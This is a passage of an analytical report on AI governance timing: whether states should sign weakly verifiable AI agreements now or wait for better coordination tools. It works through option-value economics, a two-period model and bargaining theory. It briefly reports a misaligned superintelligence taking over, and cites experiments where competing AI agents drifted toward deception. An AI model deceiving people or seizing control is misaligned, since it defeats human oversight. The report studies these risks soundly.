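# Agreeing on AI Early or Waiting for Better Coordination Tools

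## The choice between agreeing now and waiting

Governments and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can agree to limit what they build, how fast they build it or what they use it for. Each party needs a way to check that the others are complying, and for AI these checks are still weak. Suppose two rival governments could agree this year to cap the computing power either may use to train a single AI system. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, but they could not rule out hidden ones and would struggle to tell what a given chip is computing. The governments could instead wait some years, until chips carry tamper-resistant monitors or both sides trust an AI inspector to search their laboratories without leaking secrets.

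Governments already face versions of this choice. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work in practice, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

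### Terms

A coordination tool is a technology or institution that makes agreements easier to find, check or keep. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives examples in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), including software that negotiates for its owners and AI systems that check compliance with treaties. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. A lack of verification blocks many deals between states, and the essay *defense favoured coordination design sketches* calls monitoring a current bottleneck in international coordination.

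An early agreement is one that the parties sign before good tools exist to verify it. An interim agreement is an early agreement that also obliges its parties to negotiate a lasting one by a set time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar agreement with two stages. Restrictions would apply from the first stage, which would end once the parties had specified how well prepared the world must be for advanced AI. The Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework treaty on the ozone layer, initially imposed no binding limits on emissions. The proposal departs from that model because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Starting with restrictions would also let the parties see how the restrictions affect their preparations.

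The window is the period in which the parties could still reach an agreement and keep it. Lock-in means that the parties cannot change terms they would no longer choose.

### The case for waiting

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, states the argument for deferral before answering it. According to this argument, many of the hardest problems that AI will bring arise only once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If the superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it takes over, and no other preparation matters. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the remaining problems far better than they could today. Either way, early work on anything except alignment achieves little.

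MacAskill and Moorhouse think waiting is often right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a laboratory that pays chemists to search for drug candidates by hand gains only what they find before the new methods arrive. For the same reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone most preparation for nanotechnology.

Agreements seem well suited to the same approach, and the tools they need may fall well short of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves list the obstacles that AI could remove. Some deals fail because nobody discovers them, others because a party will not reveal private information or cannot credibly promise to keep its side. For example, all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. AI delegates could negotiate using secret information and then erase everything except the agreed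 terms, and new monitoring methods could confirm compliance while protecting privacy. On this view, diplomats working today on a text that nobody can check are like the chemists screening compounds by hand.

Waiting has further advantages for an AI agreement that it lacks in the drug example. A failed drug search does no harm to the next one, but an agreement that collapses amid accusations of cheating may make later talks harder. Verification with present methods is also intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips, and the authors accept that this could leak sensitive information. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, so their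 admission carries some weight.

However, better tools do not remove every danger of a bad agreement. Forethought warns that tools for making commitments could lock in choices before people are wise enough to choose well. A treaty that machines enforce perfectly is harder to escape than one that states can quietly let lapse. The analogy with drugs is also imperfect, because a chemical compound stays the same however long chemists wait to look for it, while a counterparty's leaders, interests and technology all change during the wait for an agreement.

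### When deferral fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that putting a problem off does not work under some conditions. One is that the problem arrives before the AI that could help solve it. For example, people might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because those who had seized control would also control the superintelligence.

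Limits on AI development fit this condition unusually well. Several of the most useful coordination tools would themselves be advanced AI systems, so the parties would be waiting for the same progress they want to limit, and the danger could come first. However, Forethought argues that even small speed-ups could make a protective capability arrive before the dangerous one it counters. It adds that a single actor can often pursue such a speed-up alone, while delaying a dangerous capability more often requires consensus.

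A small early agreement can also leave a larger decision for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time, which would let people consult superintelligence before settlement begins. A temporary cap on AI training would similarly postpone a larger decision about AI.

Another condition is that the rules for a distant problem are taking shape today. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite autonomous weapons, where current norms could affect how many drones countries build later, and outer space, where they expected major new agreements by about 2027. They note that the last significant space agreement stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. That durability is a reason to take part early, but also to fear lock-in.

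A precedent on autonomous weapons has been slow to form. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a deal. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The delay provides little evidence about waiting for better verification, since the main obstacle was that leading military powers wanted fewer restrictions. But it suggests that an opportunity to set norms can stay open for many years without anyone taking it.

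The choice also depends on how quickly institutions can act. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence would not necessarily shorten this by much. Parties that wait for better coordination tools before they start talking would still have to negotiate once the tools arrived, which would delay agreement further. This is a clearer reason to start talks early than to sign early. The United States and China moved towards early talks in September 2026, when they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race.

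### Why the window may close

Power shifts between the parties during a wait, and new parties appear. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A 2019 forum post, *(Or, is coordination easier in a long timeline?)*, had already pointed out that as computing becomes cheaper, more groups can afford a serious AI project, and an agreement has to bind all of them. An agreement already in force also weakens over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a breakout, which is a secret advance in breach of an agreement, meant to succeed before the others can respond. As computing power grows, the others have less time to respond.

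Technology already in use is hard to withdraw. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can currently focus on training, the costly process that produces an AI system. Once someone has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run, inspectors must also police the running of AI, which requires more invasive controls. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret facilities. Campaigners in Geneva voiced a similar fear that autonomous weapons will become too common to regulate easily.

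Improvements in algorithms make this worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their proposal would allow up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the trend continued, about five such chips would have the same potential after one year, about two would after two years, and one would be more than enough after three. By the time better monitoring is available, there might therefore be much more to monitor. An agreement that limited only chips would have the same problem, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms too.

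A less familiar reason is competition among AI systems themselves. Once many AI agents work for many owners, an owner who holds back may lose customers, money or military position to one who does not. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI has no substitute in economic or military use, so actors who restrain themselves fall irreversibly behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the effect as selection for the least conscientious, with careful actors lowering their standards to keep up. Over time, the parties with the most influence over a treaty could be those least inclined to sign one.

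Small-scale experiments give this mechanism some support. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 AI agents work on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions, and whenever one went bankrupt, an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions replaced its own. Average accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in a market that charged agents for the amount of text they produced and did not penalise mistakes, but rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could adapt to the market on purpose. In control runs that removed agents at random, accuracy moved from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that rewriting the instructions itself raised accuracy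 somewhat. They attribute the gap between each market's final accuracy and that of the control runs to selection. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their own strategies while competing for bids drifted towards deception even where honest strategies remained viable.

Neither experiment involved an agreement, and Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge a continuing dispute about how much such evolution will occur outside the laboratory. Their second market shows that competition can favor good conduct when the rules reward it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect users to prefer honest and reliable AI models. The results make it plausible that voluntary restraint weakens under competition, but they don't show how quickly.

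Some trends may widen the window instead. The 2019 post predicted that coordination would become easier as more people accepted the case for caution and as surveillance, and perhaps computer security, improved. It left open whether these trends or the opposing ones would prevail. It is also unclear how far the window is open now. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Waiting may therefore be the only option for a strict agreement at present, which leaves the choice between agreeing now and waiting only for weaker agreements.

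### Five quantities

The considerations so far reduce to four probabilities and one cost.

| Quantity | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing chance | The probability that the window shuts while the parties wait | Models of AI races; histories of negotiators who waited for better verification |
| Tool chance | The probability that much better coordination tools arrive in the period considered | Technical assessments of verification and negotiation tools |
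| Renegotiation chance | The probability that the parties upgrade an early agreement once better tools have arrived | Bargaining models; statistics on treaty revision; histories of early agreements |
| Failure chance | The probability that an early agreement collapses, for example because one party catches another cheating | Histories of early agreements; models of monitoring and breakout |
| Trust loss | How much worse off the parties are after such a collapse than if they had never signed | Laboratory experiments on broken trust; histories of failed agreements |

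A high closing chance favours signing, and a high failure chance or a large trust loss favours waiting. A high tool chance favours waiting less clearly, because better tools also help parties that have already signed if they can use them to improve their agreement. The prospect of better tools would give no reason to wait if renegotiation were certain, but parties that could never renegotiate would permanently give up the better agreement by signing early. Waiting therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, only to the extent that early terms are hard to change.

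The quantities are also correlated. Rapid progress in AI would probably raise both the tool chance and the closing chance, so better AI mediators and inspectors may arrive with less time left to use them. Weak verification has a less obvious effect on the failure chance, because it makes cheating more tempting but also harder to discover. An agreement that one side secretly breaks can survive for years while the honest side falls behind.

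## Decision theory and a worked example of the choice

### Option value

Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s. Their original case was a tract of wild land that a government could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, the land's future value is uncertain, and the government will know more about that value later. The conventional method, which replaces uncertain values with their averages and picks the option with the higher total, undervalues preserving the land, because only a government that has preserved it can use what it learns to choose the better use. Arrow and Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry made it independently the same year.

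Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The left-hand term is what the government gets on average if it learns the benefits before it chooses, and the right-hand term is what it gets if it must choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it has learned.

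Under Henry's version, which became known as the irreversibility effect, someone who expects better information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in laboratory subjects' choices. An irreversible step can still be right, because irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting now but may leave enough to justify acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that every irreversible step is a mistake.

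Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business decisions in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today brings in an average of $1,100 in today's money, a profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its average profit is $386, also in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable.

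The $86 advantage is the value of the information gained by waiting minus the cost of the delay. If the firm waited a year and then built whatever the price, it would make about $273 in today's money, so the delay alone costs $27. Seeing the new price before deciding whether to build raises the $273 to $386, so the information is worth about $114. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the environmental and business versions of option value differ, though Fisher thought they were equivalent. By Traeger's definitions, quasi-option value in this example is the $114, the value of learning for a firm that has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the $86 left after subtracting the cost of delay.

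If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should instead build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Pindyck also notes that some firms cannot wait, for instance because a patent is about to expire or a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. Fisher points out that even a firm that can wait gains nothing from flexibility unless it learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

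### Irreversible losses on both sides

If the terms of a weak agreement are hard to change, signing it is like building the factory. This would be a good reason to wait if nothing else changed in the meantime.

But AI development continues while the parties wait, and no later treaty can fully undo it. In that respect, waiting is like developing the land, and an early limit on AI is like preserving it. Arrow and Fisher's argument can therefore support either choice, depending on which loss the analyst considers.

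Environmental economists face the same difficulty. Making power stations install filters imposes irrecoverable costs, which is a reason to delay, but pollution that stays in the atmosphere does irreversible damage, which is a reason to act early. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through a case in which society can pay $2 billion to end emissions of a pollutant now, or wait ten years to find out how harmful it is. Conventional analysis favours acting now, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting and then acting only if the harm proves high is worth $87 million more.

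Small changes to the assumptions reverse this result. In the original case, 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. If the rate stays at 2% but society can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy after ten years, acting now is better by $98 million. The recoverable share must be above about 75% for this to hold. For an AI agreement, the chance of renegotiation plays much the same role as the recoverable share, because it determines how much of an early mistake the parties can correct.

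More general models do not settle the direction either. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports a result by Charles Kolstad for a pollutant that never disappears. If all of the policy's costs are recoverable, the prospect of faster learning justifies lower initial emissions. If some are unrecoverable, uncertainty may justify either higher or lower initial emissions.

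The answer also depends on how the parties learn. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone develops the land from information that only development can produce. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. The case for acting early, at least on a small scale, is stronger when only action produces the information. Verification of AI agreements involves both kinds of learning. Engineers can build chip monitors and test them against attacks without a treaty, but governments can hardly learn how a rival will treat inspectors or respond to an accusation of cheating until some agreement is in force.

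Economists disagree about the timing of AI adoption for a similar reason. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replies that this result assumes time alone reveals the harms. If regulators learn about harms only from AI in use, faster adoption can be better, especially if they can reverse it. But reversal may be impossible for the dangers that an international agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt should not be postponed, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. If governments wait for a clear sign of danger, the dangerous system might already exist when they see it.

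### A model with two periods

A simple model lets us compare these considerations. It treats the parties as a single decision-maker that wants the best joint outcome. No agreement is worth 0. A weak agreement, the best the parties can reach with present tools, is worth B. A good agreement, which requires much better tools, is worth G. In the first period the parties either sign the weak agreement or wait. Better tools arrive before the second period with probability q, the tool chance.

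If the parties wait, the window closes with probability c, the closing chance, and they end up with nothing. If it stays open, they sign the good agreement if the tools have arrived and the weak one if not. The value of waiting is therefore

(1 − c) × [qG + (1 − q)B].

If the parties sign early, the agreement collapses with probability f, the failure chance. They then lose L, the trust loss, compared with never having signed. If the agreement survives and the tools arrive, the parties manage to upgrade it with probability r, the renegotiation chance. Otherwise they keep the weak agreement. The value of signing early is

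(1 − f) × [qrG + (1 − qr)B] − fL.

The second formula omits the closing chance because the model assumes that an agreement in force keeps the window open. This assumption is reasonable if the agreement restrains the developments that would otherwise close the window, but it may fail over time. In one example from Gan's model of AI agreements, cooperation can last only until about month 19.

The following values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The scale is arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of G, B and L matter.

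| Symbol | Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Value of a good agreement | 100 |
| B | Value of a weak agreement | 40 |
| q | Tool chance | 60% |
| c | Closing chance | 30% |
| r | Renegotiation chance | 50% |
| f | Failure chance | 20% |
| L | Trust loss | 20 |

Parties that wait and find the window still open get 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 on average. The window has a 70% chance of staying open, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 76 = 53.2. An early agreement that survives becomes a good one only if both the tools and the renegotiation succeed. The chance of that is 30%, so a surviving agreement is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 on average. An early agreement also has a 20% chance of collapsing, with a loss of 20, so signing early is worth 0.8 × 58 − 0.2 × 20 = 42.4, which is 10.8 less than waiting.

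On these numbers, a government could not justify delay by the value of keeping its options open alone. If the window could not close and early agreements could not collapse, waiting would be worth 76 and signing 58, so the option value is 18. The risk that the window closes lowers the value of waiting by 22.8, which is more than the option value. Waiting comes out ahead only because the risk of collapse lowers the value of signing by 15.6.

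### When signing early wins

Signing early is better than waiting if the chance of losing the opportunity to agree is high enough. The threshold depends mostly on how likely the parties are to renegotiate and how likely the early agreement is to collapse.

| Assumptions | Value of signing early | Closing chance above which signing wins |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 42.4 | 44% |
| Renegotiation chance of 80% | 51.0 | 33% |
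| Certain renegotiation | 56.8 | 25% |
| No chance of collapse | 58.0 | 24% |
| Certain renegotiation and no chance of collapse | 76.0 | 0% |

The bottom row shows that signing early is better at any closing chance above zero if renegotiation is certain and collapse is impossible. Supporters of early agreements often say that the parties can always fix the terms later, which requires both assumptions. If only one holds, the closing chance must still exceed about a quarter for signing early to be better.

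Better prospects for coordination tools can strengthen or weaken the case for waiting, depending on the chance of renegotiation. When that chance is 50%, the threshold rises from 30% to 48% as the probability that the tools arrive goes from 0% to 100%, so better prospects favour waiting. When renegotiation is certain, the threshold falls from 30% to 24% over the same range, because parties that have already signed can also use the new tools. With the other values unchanged, the effect reverses when the chance of renegotiation is 87.5%.

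Some of the model's simplifications favour waiting. A weak agreement can collapse if the parties sign it early but not if they sign it late, although a late agreement without better tools would be just as hard to verify. If the late agreement had the same chance of failure and the same loss of trust, the value of waiting would fall to 49.8 and the threshold to 40%. The model also assigns no value to limits in force during the first period. If those limits were worth 10.8, about a quarter of the value of the weak agreement, signing early would be as good as waiting.

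Dropping the assumption that an agreement keeps the window open has the opposite effect, making signing early less valuable. If there were still a 30% chance that an upgrade became impossible, but the weak terms stayed in place, signing early would be worth 38.1 instead of 42.4. It would be worth even less if the weak terms were lost too.

### A narrow agreement as a hedge

The parties could also sign a small agreement now, such as a promise to notify each other before very large training runs, and leave the main terms open. Companies have a similar choice when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares a limited pilot with immediate deployment and with waiting. The pilot costs less than full deployment and teaches the company how AI works in its own business, but it is worthwhile only if it improves the company's options when it later decides about deployment.

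Suppose a narrow agreement has a 5% chance of collapse and a trust loss of 5. If it survives and the window stays open, the parties go on to sign a good or a weak agreement exactly as if they had waited, which is worth 76 on average. If the window closes, they keep the narrow agreement, worth 15. Writing c′ for the closing chance once the narrow agreement is in force, the hedge is worth

0.95 × [(1 − c′) × 76 + c′ × 15] − 0.05 × 5.

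| Effect of the narrow agreement on the window | Closing chance | Value of the hedge | Value of simply waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it open more often | 15% | 63.3 | 53.2 |
| No effect | 30% | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| Closes it more often through false assurance | 40% | 48.8 | 53.2 |

Regular contact between officials might keep the window open by making a larger agreement easier to negotiate. But a narrow agreement might convince governments that they have dealt with the problem, so that they stop working on a stronger agreement while development continues. The hedge is better than waiting only if the chance of the window closing stays below about 32%. The original chance was 30%, so a small amount of false assurance would remove the hedge's advantage.

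Most of the narrow agreement's potential gain comes from lowering the chance that the window closes. If that chance stays at 30%, the agreement adds only 1.4 to the value of waiting, because the risk of collapse offsets most of the benefit of having something in place if the window closes. Each percentage point cut from that chance adds about 0.6. Negotiators who want a hedge should therefore care more about whether the first agreement makes the next one likelier than about how much it restricts.

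The calculation also assumes that a narrow agreement does not affect the terms of its successor. If the parties came to treat its definitions or exemptions as settled, the hedge would have some of the disadvantages of signing the weak agreement early.

### What information is worth

The parties could try to find out more before they choose. The usual measure of the benefit is the expected value of perfect information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) defines this as the difference between the best result from choosing now and the average result from choosing once the uncertainty is gone.

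Suppose the closing chance is 10% with probability 2/3 and 70% with probability 1/3. The average is still 30%, so parties that must choose at once should wait and get 53.2. If they could first learn which figure was right, they would wait at 10% and get 68.4. At 70%, waiting would be worth only 22.8, so they would sign early and get 42.4. Their average result would be 59.7, about 6.5 more than if they chose at once. The parties should not give up more than this to get the information, including anything they lose while the research takes place.

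Information has no value here if it cannot change the choice, however much uncertainty it removes. If the closing chance were either 20% or 40%, the parties would wait rather than sign, since both figures are below the 44% threshold. A study to find out which figure was correct would therefore not help them decide.

The same method can compare research questions. Starting again from the illustrative values, suppose the parties could buy one perfect forecast before choosing.

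| Event that the parties could forecast | Gain from a perfect forecast |
|---|---|
| Whether the window will close if they wait | 12.7 |
| Whether an early agreement will collapse | 3.8 |
| Whether they will manage to renegotiate | 1.8 |
| Whether better tools will arrive | 0 |

The zero is surprising, because the prospect of better tools is the main reason to wait. If the parties knew the tools would arrive, waiting would be better, 70 to 52. If they knew the tools wouldn't arrive, both choices would be worth 28, so they would have no reason to switch. The tie is a coincidence of the chosen values, and other values could change the order of the table.

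If work on the tools raises the chance of getting them by ten percentage points, the value of waiting rises by 4.2 and the value of signing early rises by 2.4. Governments that cannot agree on when to sign therefore still have a shared reason to pay for research on verification.

### Rivals and unknown probabilities

The model treats closure, collapse and renegotiation as chance events, like the widget price. In practice, a rival decides whether to cheat, stall or reopen the terms based on what it expects the other side to do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models an AI race in which rivals weigh the fear of being overtaken against the value of waiting.

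A rival also weakens the comparison with financial options. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that a decision made in stages is a true option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful choice when the time comes. The widget firm meets these conditions, since nobody can stop it from building next year and it loses little by waiting. A government that postpones a treaty has no guaranteed right to sign one later, because the other government must also agree, and its downside is not limited if someone builds a dangerous system in the meantime.

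The model also multiplies the tool chance and the closing chance as if they were independent, which they probably are not. Suppose fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. Under fast progress the tool chance is 90% and the closing chance 50%, and under slow progress they are 30% and 10%. The averages are the same as before, but waiting is now worth 49.6 instead of 53.2, because the tools are most likely to arrive under fast progress, when the parties are also most likely to have lost the chance to use them. Signing early is still worth 42.4 on average. Parties that knew progress would be fast should sign, since signing would be worth 49.6 and waiting 47.0. If they knew it would be slow, they should wait, since waiting would be worth 52.2 and signing 35.2.

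None of these probabilities rests on a long record of similar cases. Domestic regulators have the same problem when they try to slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that such rules depend on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured, and that a regulator must commit to a rule before finding out. He therefore calculates how productive the research would have to be for the rules to work. In his main scenario, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he estimates from forecasters' judgments.

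The thresholds for the closing chance serve a similar purpose. Governments do not need an exact estimate of this chance if they can agree that it is well above or well below 44%. However, the threshold depends on the chances of renegotiation and failure, which are also uncertain.

If the parties can give only a range for each probability, the choice also depends on their attitude to risk. For example, if they know only that the closing chance is between 10% and 70%, parties that act on a best guess of 30% would wait. Parties that want the best worst-case result would sign, because signing is worth 42.4 in the worst case and waiting only 22.8. But if the failure chance could also be as high as 50%, the worst case for signing would fall to 19.0, and these parties would wait too.

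## Bargaining models of delay and renegotiation

The two-period model leaves out bargaining between the governments. Each government wants terms that favour it and decides how long to hold out for them, how to prepare for the next talks and when to walk away. Political scientists and economists have modelled these decisions for agreements on trade, arms and pollution. Their models mostly bear on how likely the window is to close and how likely the parties are to improve an early agreement.

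### Why durable agreements take longer to reach

Before states can enforce an agreement, they must choose one of its many possible versions. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) therefore models cooperation in two phases. Two states first bargain over two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. They then carry out the chosen deal, and either state can profit from cheating until the other notices.

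The second phase determines which deals are worth discussing. Suppose a deal gives state 1 a benefit of z a year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − z. A state that cheats gets a higher benefit, a, until the other detects it after Δ years. Cooperation then ends for good, which costs state 1 an amount c₁ a year and state 2 an amount c₂. If r is the rate at which the states discount the future, state 1 keeps the deal as long as

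rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁) / (a − z)].

State 2 faces the same condition, with c₂ in place of c₁ and 1 − z in place of z. A deal is easier to enforce if the states are patient, cheating is detected quickly, they gain little by cheating and a breakdown would harm them badly. If no deal meets the condition, neither side has a reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects such states to discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. The Shenzhen pledge on military AI is so far an example of a vague agreement.

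If both deals are enforceable, each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. When they do not settle at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x is state 1's benefit from the deal it prefers and y its benefit from the other. The table applies both formulas to invented values: x is 0.6, y is 0.4, a breakdown costs each state 0.2 a year and a cheat gets 5 a year.

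| Discount rate | Longest detection time at which the deal holds | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 10% | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 5% | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures. Patient states have more to lose from a breakdown, so they can tolerate slower detection. But better terms are also worth more to them, and a year without an agreement matters less, so they bargain harder.

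By the same reasoning, states settle sooner if the gains from cooperation will last only a short time, because they have less to win by holding out. An interim agreement should therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one. Talks should also move faster when the opportunity to agree is running out, provided that both sides believe it is. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the decisive concessions came just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out in 1967. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves have had little effect.

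A government may also hold out because it expects to grow stronger. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has a similar reason to delay, however good verification becomes.

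Fearon's result depends on states having only two possible deals to choose from. If they can also agree on a compromise between the two and know each other's interests, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure of each other's interests, the models' predictions conflict, and in some, more patient states again delay longer. The historical evidence is also weak. Fearon notes that border disputes drag on while governments quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets, but these cases differ in many ways besides how long the agreement will last.

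Still, the model shows a delay that the earlier calculation left out by assuming that the parties would sign a good agreement as soon as better tools arrived. Hard bargaining over the terms of a durable agreement would begin once better verification made it enforceable. With the illustrative values, waiting loses its advantage if the chance that the window closes during this bargaining exceeds about 20%. An early agreement also requires bargaining, but probably less if its term is short.

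### Limited terms and the coffee agreement

States often cannot tell in advance who will gain most from an agreement. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) models states that learn this from experience and can then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are about how the gains will be divided, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate it. Noise, Koremenos's term for variation in results that the agreement did not cause, makes them less likely to do this. When there is a lot of noise, several years of experience teach the parties little about how the agreement is working, so a planned renegotiation is worth less.

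The 1962 International Coffee Agreement shows how a limited term can make a deal possible. The agreement set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee, and importing countries helped to enforce them. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) recounts that Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers whose output was growing fast wanted flexible terms. The quotas also determined voting power, so a permanent division would have been almost impossible to agree on. A fixed term with renegotiation at the end gave every exporter a reason to comply until then. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the last.

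The limited term probably also persuaded the United States to join. The US government disliked cartels but feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would not have accepted an indefinite commitment. She argues that how long cooperation lasts matters more than how long any single agreement does.

It would also be uncertain who gains from an AI agreement. A cap on computing power might hurt the country with more chips, or it might protect that country's lead by keeping its rival from catching up. But the results would be much noisier than coffee exports. If a rival's progress slowed under a weakly verified cap, the other side could not easily tell whether the rival was complying, had run into technical trouble or was hiding its best systems. Better verification would reduce this noise, so renegotiation would be more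 useful after the tools arrive than before.

### When learning ends an agreement

In Koremenos's model, the parties can adjust their terms when they learn who is gaining. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies parties that can only stay or leave. The agreement favours one of two parties, but at first nobody knows which. Disputes arise at random, and the first ruling reveals which party the agreement favours. The other party then leaves, because it cannot be penalised for leaving.

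Suppose each party gets 1 a year without an agreement. Under an agreement, the favoured party gets 4 a year on average and the other gets nothing. A party joins only if it sees at least a 25% chance of being the favoured one. If both think one of them has an 80% chance, the other has only a 20% chance and refuses, although the agreement would double their combined benefit from 2 to 4. Some worthwhile agreements therefore never form, and those that do eventually collapse. Bowen and colleagues see this pattern in the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which the United States disabled in 2019 after repeated rulings against its protective tariffs.

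In an earlier version of the model, by Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2023), a single favourable ruling does not settle who is favoured, and an agreement can end too quickly or last too long. Vague terms slow learning and prolong the agreement, while precedents shorten it. In the 2025 version, an agreement cannot last too long, because a longer one is always better for society.

Learning has a different value in the two models because only one allows renegotiation. When the parties can renegotiate, they can respond to evidence that one side is losing by compensating it, but otherwise that evidence gives the losing side a reason to leave. Monitoring an AI agreement would expose cheating, but it might also show one government how far behind the agreement was leaving it. Better monitoring would therefore make an early agreement more likely to collapse if it had no workable procedure for revision.

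### Preparing for the next negotiation

Expecting to renegotiate an agreement can do harm before the renegotiation happens. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) reviews models in which each party harms the others and can invest in technology that makes restraint cheaper. He built the models for pollution, but the mechanism is more general. It requires that the parties can agree on limits to each other's conduct but not on each other's investments, which are hard to verify.

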